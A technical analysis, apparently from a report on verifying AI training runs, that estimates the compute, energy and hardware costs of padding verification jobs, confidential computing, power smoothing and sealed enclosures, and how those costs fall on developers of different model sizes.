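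Observers can therefore probably make rough estimates of the size of verification jobs too. The largest underestimate in the V100 test was 41 percent, which is still within a factor of two of the true value. If each size class is double the one before, a prover who leaves a job unpadded should expect a well-equipped observer to identify the right class or, at worst, a neighbouring one. An observer who can calibrate the program could plausibly get within about 10 percent, but no one has demonstrated this on large models.

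The accuracy of these estimates could depend on where the sensor is. The V100 and Jetson estimates both relied on sensors built into the hardware, which an outsider may not be able to read. Kimpson instead used a probe on the power supply of an H200, but did not estimate model size. A meter further from the chips would give noisier readings.

A less precise meter would be enough for the operator of a shared site, because the checkpoint transfer already gives the approximate number of parameters. A power company would have to estimate everything from the electricity supply alone.

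## What each protection costs

Two numbers determine most of the cost of padding. One is s, the share of the training run that the verifier checks. The other is the padding factor k, which is the work a padded job does divided by the work it needs to do. As a fraction of the computation in the original training run, the checks cost

overhead = s × k

Without padding, k is 1, and the checks cost exactly the share of the run that they repeat.

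### The 70-billion-parameter example

In the earlier audit, the verifier uses about 44,000 H100-hours to rerun 1 percent of a 70-billion-parameter model's training. If padding changes only the apparent number of parameters and every job still processes the same number of tokens, the work is proportional to the number of parameters, so k is the size limit divided by 70 billion.

| Policy | Padding factor | Share of training compute | H100-hours |
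|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 1% | 44,000 |
| Size classes 10 percent apart | At most 1.1 | At most 1.1% | At most 49,000 |
| Class capped at 128 billion parameters | 1.8 | 1.8% | 81,000 |
| One budget sized for 2 trillion parameters | 29 | 29% | 1.26 million |

If the parties also pad the number of tokens, the factors multiply. The fixed budget described earlier allowed for twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens per step, so it quadrupled the work, and its overhead would be 4 percent.

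Running each check on several clusters multiplies the overhead again. The three clusters in Cankaya's evaluation environment all repeat the computation, which raises the overhead to 3 percent without padding, 5.5 percent with the 128-billion class and 86 percent with the 2-trillion budget.

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Share of training compute is a reasonable substitute for share of cost if the checks run on similar chips. Rerunning 1 percent of the training therefore reaches the ideal limit before any padding is added. The 128-billion class stays below 10 percent even on three clusters, while the 2-trillion budget exceeds 10 percent on just one.

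The parties can use less compute by checking less, since longer runs don't need more random checks. According to Cankaya, smaller samples also make the statistics more favourable. The 70-billion-parameter run has 3.75 million steps. Checking 300 stretches of 100 steps covers 0.8 percent of them, and 300 stretches of 10 steps covers 0.08 percent. With the shorter stretches, even the 2-trillion budget would use only 2.3 percent of the training compute, or 6.9 percent on three clusters.

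Shorter stretches need more storage because each stretch starts from its own checkpoint. At 840 GB per checkpoint, saving one every 100 steps takes about 32 petabytes, and saving one every 10 steps takes 315. The prover could instead save one every 200 steps, keep only hashes of the checkpoints in between, and recreate a missing checkpoint when the verifier asks for it. That would take 16 petabytes of storage and about 100 extra steps per check, or 0.8 percent of the training compute. It works only if the training program gives bit-identical results. Otherwise the recreated checkpoint wouldn't match its hash.

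### The average cost of size classes

A 70-billion-parameter model is near the bottom of a class that runs from 64 to 128 billion, so it needs more padding than most models in the class. We can find the average padding by assuming that each class limit is r times the one below and that model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many models between 1 and 2 billion parameters as between 500 billion and 1 trillion.

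A class with upper limit C holds models from C/r to C. On a logarithmic scale, the probability density of size N within the class is 1/(N ln r), so the average size is

∫ N × 1/(N ln r) dN = (C − C/r) / ln r = C(r − 1) / (r ln r)

Every padded job does the work of a model of size C. Dividing C by the average size gives the total padded work over the total real work:

k = r ln r / (r − 1)

The table applies this to models with 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, counting leakage as before. If the verifier checks 1 percent of the training, the overhead in percent equals the average padding factor, so a factor of 2, for example, would mean 2 percent overhead.

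| Step between classes (r) | Number of classes | Leakage | Average padding factor | Highest padding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 73 | 6.2 bits | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.39 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.85 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 2.56 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 6.9 | 1,000 |

Size classes 10 percent apart add very little overhead, but they hide almost nothing from an observer who can measure size to within 5 percent. That observer learns up to 6.1 bits even without padding. Classes this narrow help only against much more precise measurements. An observer accurate to 0.1 percent could learn 11.8 bits from an unpadded job, and the classes would limit this to 6.2 bits.

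Against the observer with 5 percent accuracy, doubling classes remove 2.8 bits and add 0.39 percent to the training compute. Merging all ten classes into one removes the other 3.3 bits but adds a further 5.5 percent, about 12 times as much compute per bit. A prover who can accept disclosing a rough size therefore has a strong financial reason to stop at doubling classes.

These averages cover only the number of parameters. If the parties also use doubling classes for tokens per step and number of steps, and the three quantities vary independently, the average combined factor is 1.39 cubed, or about 2.7.

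### Waiting, energy and spare capacity

The padding factor counts operations, but not every measurement requires extra operations to hide.

The environment can hide a job's duration from a verifier who sees only the verdict by holding the result and starting the next job. On the timetable of five verdicts a night, this delay stretches the 375 reruns from 29 days to 75. If the verifier can also see when the machines become free, the machines have to stay assigned to the job until its deadline. In the 128-billion class, a rerun that needs 1.8 hours then occupies its 64 chips for 3.4 hours, and the waiting adds up to about 37,000 chip-hours over the audit.

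Chips can hide their power use by doing dummy work instead of waiting, which adds 94 kilowatt-hours to the 114 each rerun needs. The extra energy totals 35 megawatt-hours over the audit and costs $3,500 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips' time during the wait costs $73,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, whether or not they do dummy work, so the dummy work adds only about 5 percent to the cost of the delay.

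Meta's experience supports this ranking. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report that data centres and chips cost far more than electricity. But they also describe power supply as a tighter limit on AI growth than chip supply. A site at its power limit would have to give up useful computation to run dummy work, which matters for a large cluster but very little for three racks.

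Hiding memory use requires spare capacity. The 128-billion-parameter class takes up 2 TB before activations, and the 64 chips already have 5.1 TB. The 2-trillion-parameter budget takes up 32 TB, which requires at least 400 H100s. A neutral facility would have to buy those chips before its first audit, even if every model it checked in the first year was small.

Padding the checkpoint transfer adds little time. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the unpadded 840 GB checkpoint takes 17 seconds, one padded for the 128-billion-parameter class takes 31 seconds, and one padded for 2 trillion parameters takes 8 minutes. Sending the traffic between machines at a fixed rate, as in Lee and colleagues' system, adds only a few percent of overhead.

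### Measured overheads of encrypted machines

Several groups have measured how much a TEE slows down AI work. These costs come on top of padding.

Vaswani and colleagues put the overhead of ITX, the TEE for Graphcore chips, at under 5 percent, a figure that describes long jobs. Training their largest network took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, or 3 percent longer, but training the smallest took 58 percent longer. Encryption during the run caused 4 percent of the overhead, and nearly all the rest came from setting up the TEE and shutting it down. A fixed delay of about half a minute would add 0.5 percent to a 1.8-hour rerun and 5 percent to an 11-minute rerun of 10 steps. A cluster might take longer to set up than the single chip in this test.

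*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200s, which are current NVIDIA chips.

| Training job | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
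| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between chips. The calculations ran at full speed, power draw didn't increase, and the driver reserved a fixed 700 MB of memory on each chip. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training, but a rerun has to use the same format as the original run. A prover who trained in 8-bit would therefore have the larger slowdown.

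Only the checks run in confidential mode, so a 13 percent slowdown would raise their share of the training compute from 1.8 to 2.1 percent for the 128-billion class. The slowdown could be larger for a rerun on 64 chips, which would need several servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and a graphics chip's memory, so data sent between servers has to pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect.

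Slowdowns vary more for jobs that test a finished model. Asad and Grunseid found slowdowns of 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Much of the difference comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the graphics chip, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per token, sending them one by one made the job take 2.4 times as long, while bundling them all into one reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. The slowdown was also larger for short answers, at 14 percent for 256 tokens of output compared with about 1 percent for 2,048 tokens, so confidential mode could slow a benchmark of brief answers more than one of long essays.

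*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports larger losses on the newer B300. Matrix multiplication ran as fast as in normal mode, but dense models generated text 13 to 22 percent more slowly. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the default software, although the hardware could have moved the data in well under a minute. Such a delay hardly matters in a 1.8-hour rerun but would lengthen an 11-minute one by more than a third.

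During training on older graphics chips without TEEs, a TEE in the main processor can spot-check the chips' calculations. Ge and colleagues measured an overhead of 4.4 to 14.9 percent for this method. That overhead applies to the whole training run, so it exceeds the overhead of rerunning 1 percent of the run in the 128-billion class. Language-model training took 8 to 9.2 times as long when it ran entirely inside the processor's TEE. Zero-knowledge proofs have a far higher overhead. If the thousandfold overhead that Ge and colleagues cite for small models also held for large ones, proving 0.08 percent of the steps would take 80 percent as much computation as the training run.

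### Measured overheads of constant-time code

The overhead of hiding memory accesses depends on whether the method is specific to machine learning. *EnclaveTree* (2022) cites an overhead of about 51 times for OBFUSCURO, a general-purpose system that hides the memory accesses of programs in a TEE. OBFUSCURO uses oblivious RAM, which keeps moving data around in memory so that the addresses reveal nothing.

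Neural networks already come close to constant-time execution, so they need much less protection. The 2021 survey *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* reports an overhead of 0.02 percent for training a convolutional network with protected memory accesses, and an average of 17.18 percent for a system called Privado. These results predate today's large language models, and the methods don't hide a model's size.

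Protection may take much more compute for mixture-of-experts models. In the 128-expert layer described earlier, reserving room for every token in every expert multiplies the experts' computation by 32. If the experts did nearly all of a model's computation, checking 1 percent of its training this way would take about 32 percent of the training compute, more than the 2-trillion budget takes in the dense example.

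### Keeping power steady

Operators of large clusters already use dummy work to smooth their power draw, because sudden swings can damage equipment on the electricity grid. Their measurements of this smoothing are the best available evidence of how much overhead hiding the rhythm of training steps would add.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods developed or tested at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. One is Firefly, a program that starts extra matrix multiplications when a chip's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it had to read the chip's activity every millisecond, which occupied many processor cores.

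NVIDIA's GB200 can also enforce a minimum power level in hardware. In a simulation based on a real training job, a minimum of 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Power can still rise briefly to at least 110 percent, so swings of 20 percent of rated power remain. A grid operator might accept those swings, but an observer could probably still use them to count the steps.

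The third option is to store energy in each rack, using storage that charges when the chips pause and discharges when they work. This wastes no energy in principle, but it requires extra hardware. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), capacitor-based storage can smooth changes that last from milliseconds to seconds, but not minutes. Such storage could hide short pauses between steps, but not the start and end of a 1.8-hour job.

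Ardestani and colleagues describe the largest trial, on a cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips. A small program runs dummy calculations continuously and gives way when it detects that the training job needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3 percent. The regular pulses disappeared from the power readings of a region-scale training job. But Ardestani and colleagues were trying to protect the grid, and did not test whether someone with a faster meter closer to the chips could still detect the pulses.

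Slowdowns of 3 to 5 percent would barely change the cost of an audit, since they apply only to the checks.

### The price of a sealed room

MIRI gives the most detailed estimate for isolation. It puts the materials for its enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors at $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the cost of the equipment inside, assuming $4 million per rack.

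This estimate rests on a three-week survey and assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. Power filters are the main uncertainty, since manufacturers currently make most of them to order by hand. For pre-training, converting the optical signals at the boundary would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. A guard post staffed around the clock needs four or five people, so at an assumed $100,000 per person, one year of staffing would cost more than the materials. Each inspection of a ten-rack sample would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

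MIRI's figure is for ordinary servers. An evaluation environment needs a much tighter seal, but it may contain only three racks, which would cost $12 million. Even if sealing them cost $1.5 million, ten times the upper estimate for eight racks, the total would be $13.5 million. At the same price per rack, Meta's 83,000 chips would cost about $4.6 billion, so the environment and its seal would add 0.3 percent to that cost. For an operator with only eight racks, they would add over 40 percent, far above Cankaya's 10 percent limit.

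Three racks can't check 1 percent of the work of a very large cluster. If each of the three parties has one rack of 72 chips, and all chips are equally fast, the environment can rerun 1 percent of the work of at most 7,200 chips. For a cluster of 83,000 chips, the share falls to 0.09 percent. This could still be enough if the rerun stretches are short, but a larger share would require more racks.

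Keeping the power draw constant is cheap at this scale. Three clusters of 64 H100s that together drew a constant 185 kilowatts for 75 days would use 333 megawatt-hours. The reruns need 128 of those, and heaters would use the other 205, adding about $20,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Who pays for the largest model's secrecy

With a single budget, the average padding factor of 6.9 conceals a very uneven distribution. The average divides total padded work by total real work, and large models account for most of the real work. Averaged over developers, with each one's padding factor counted equally, the result is

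(r − 1) / ln r

For a single class from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, this gives an average factor of 145. The developer of the largest model needs no padding, while the developer of the smallest does 1,000 times the necessary work. If the largest model in each class is instead twice the size of the smallest, the average factor is 1.44 and no developer's factor exceeds 2.

Suppose ten developers train on the same number of tokens, nine with 70-billion-parameter models and one with a 2-trillion-parameter model. Under a common budget, each would use 1.26 million H100-hours, which is 29 percent of the training compute for each of the nine and 1 percent for the tenth. The smaller developers could hide their model sizes from one another in the 128-billion-parameter class for 1.8 percent of their training compute. The extra padding mainly keeps the largest developer from standing out. If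 that developer doubled the size of its model, the H100-hours required of the others would double too.

This is an argument for sharing the overhead in proportion to training compute. Each of the ten developers would then have an overhead of 7.6 percent, which is within Cankaya's limit. The largest developer could object that smaller ones benefit too, since a common budget hides how far behind they are. It might also prefer to disclose its size class and accept an overhead of 1 percent. In an agreement between two states, the state with smaller models would similarly have to decide whether to accept overhead that conceals its rival's progress.

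A fixed number of checks also adds proportionally more computation to a small training run, even without padding. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step, takes 375,000 steps. Checking 300 stretches of 100 steps would repeat 8 percent of its training, compared with 0.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Padding those checks to match a 2-trillion-parameter model would make them take 23 times as much computation as the training itself.

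An agreement could avoid this by exempting small models. If it covered only models from 70 billion to 2 trillion parameters, the average padding factor for a single class would be 3.5, and no developer would do more than 29 times the necessary work. But the exemption would reveal which developers were below the threshold.
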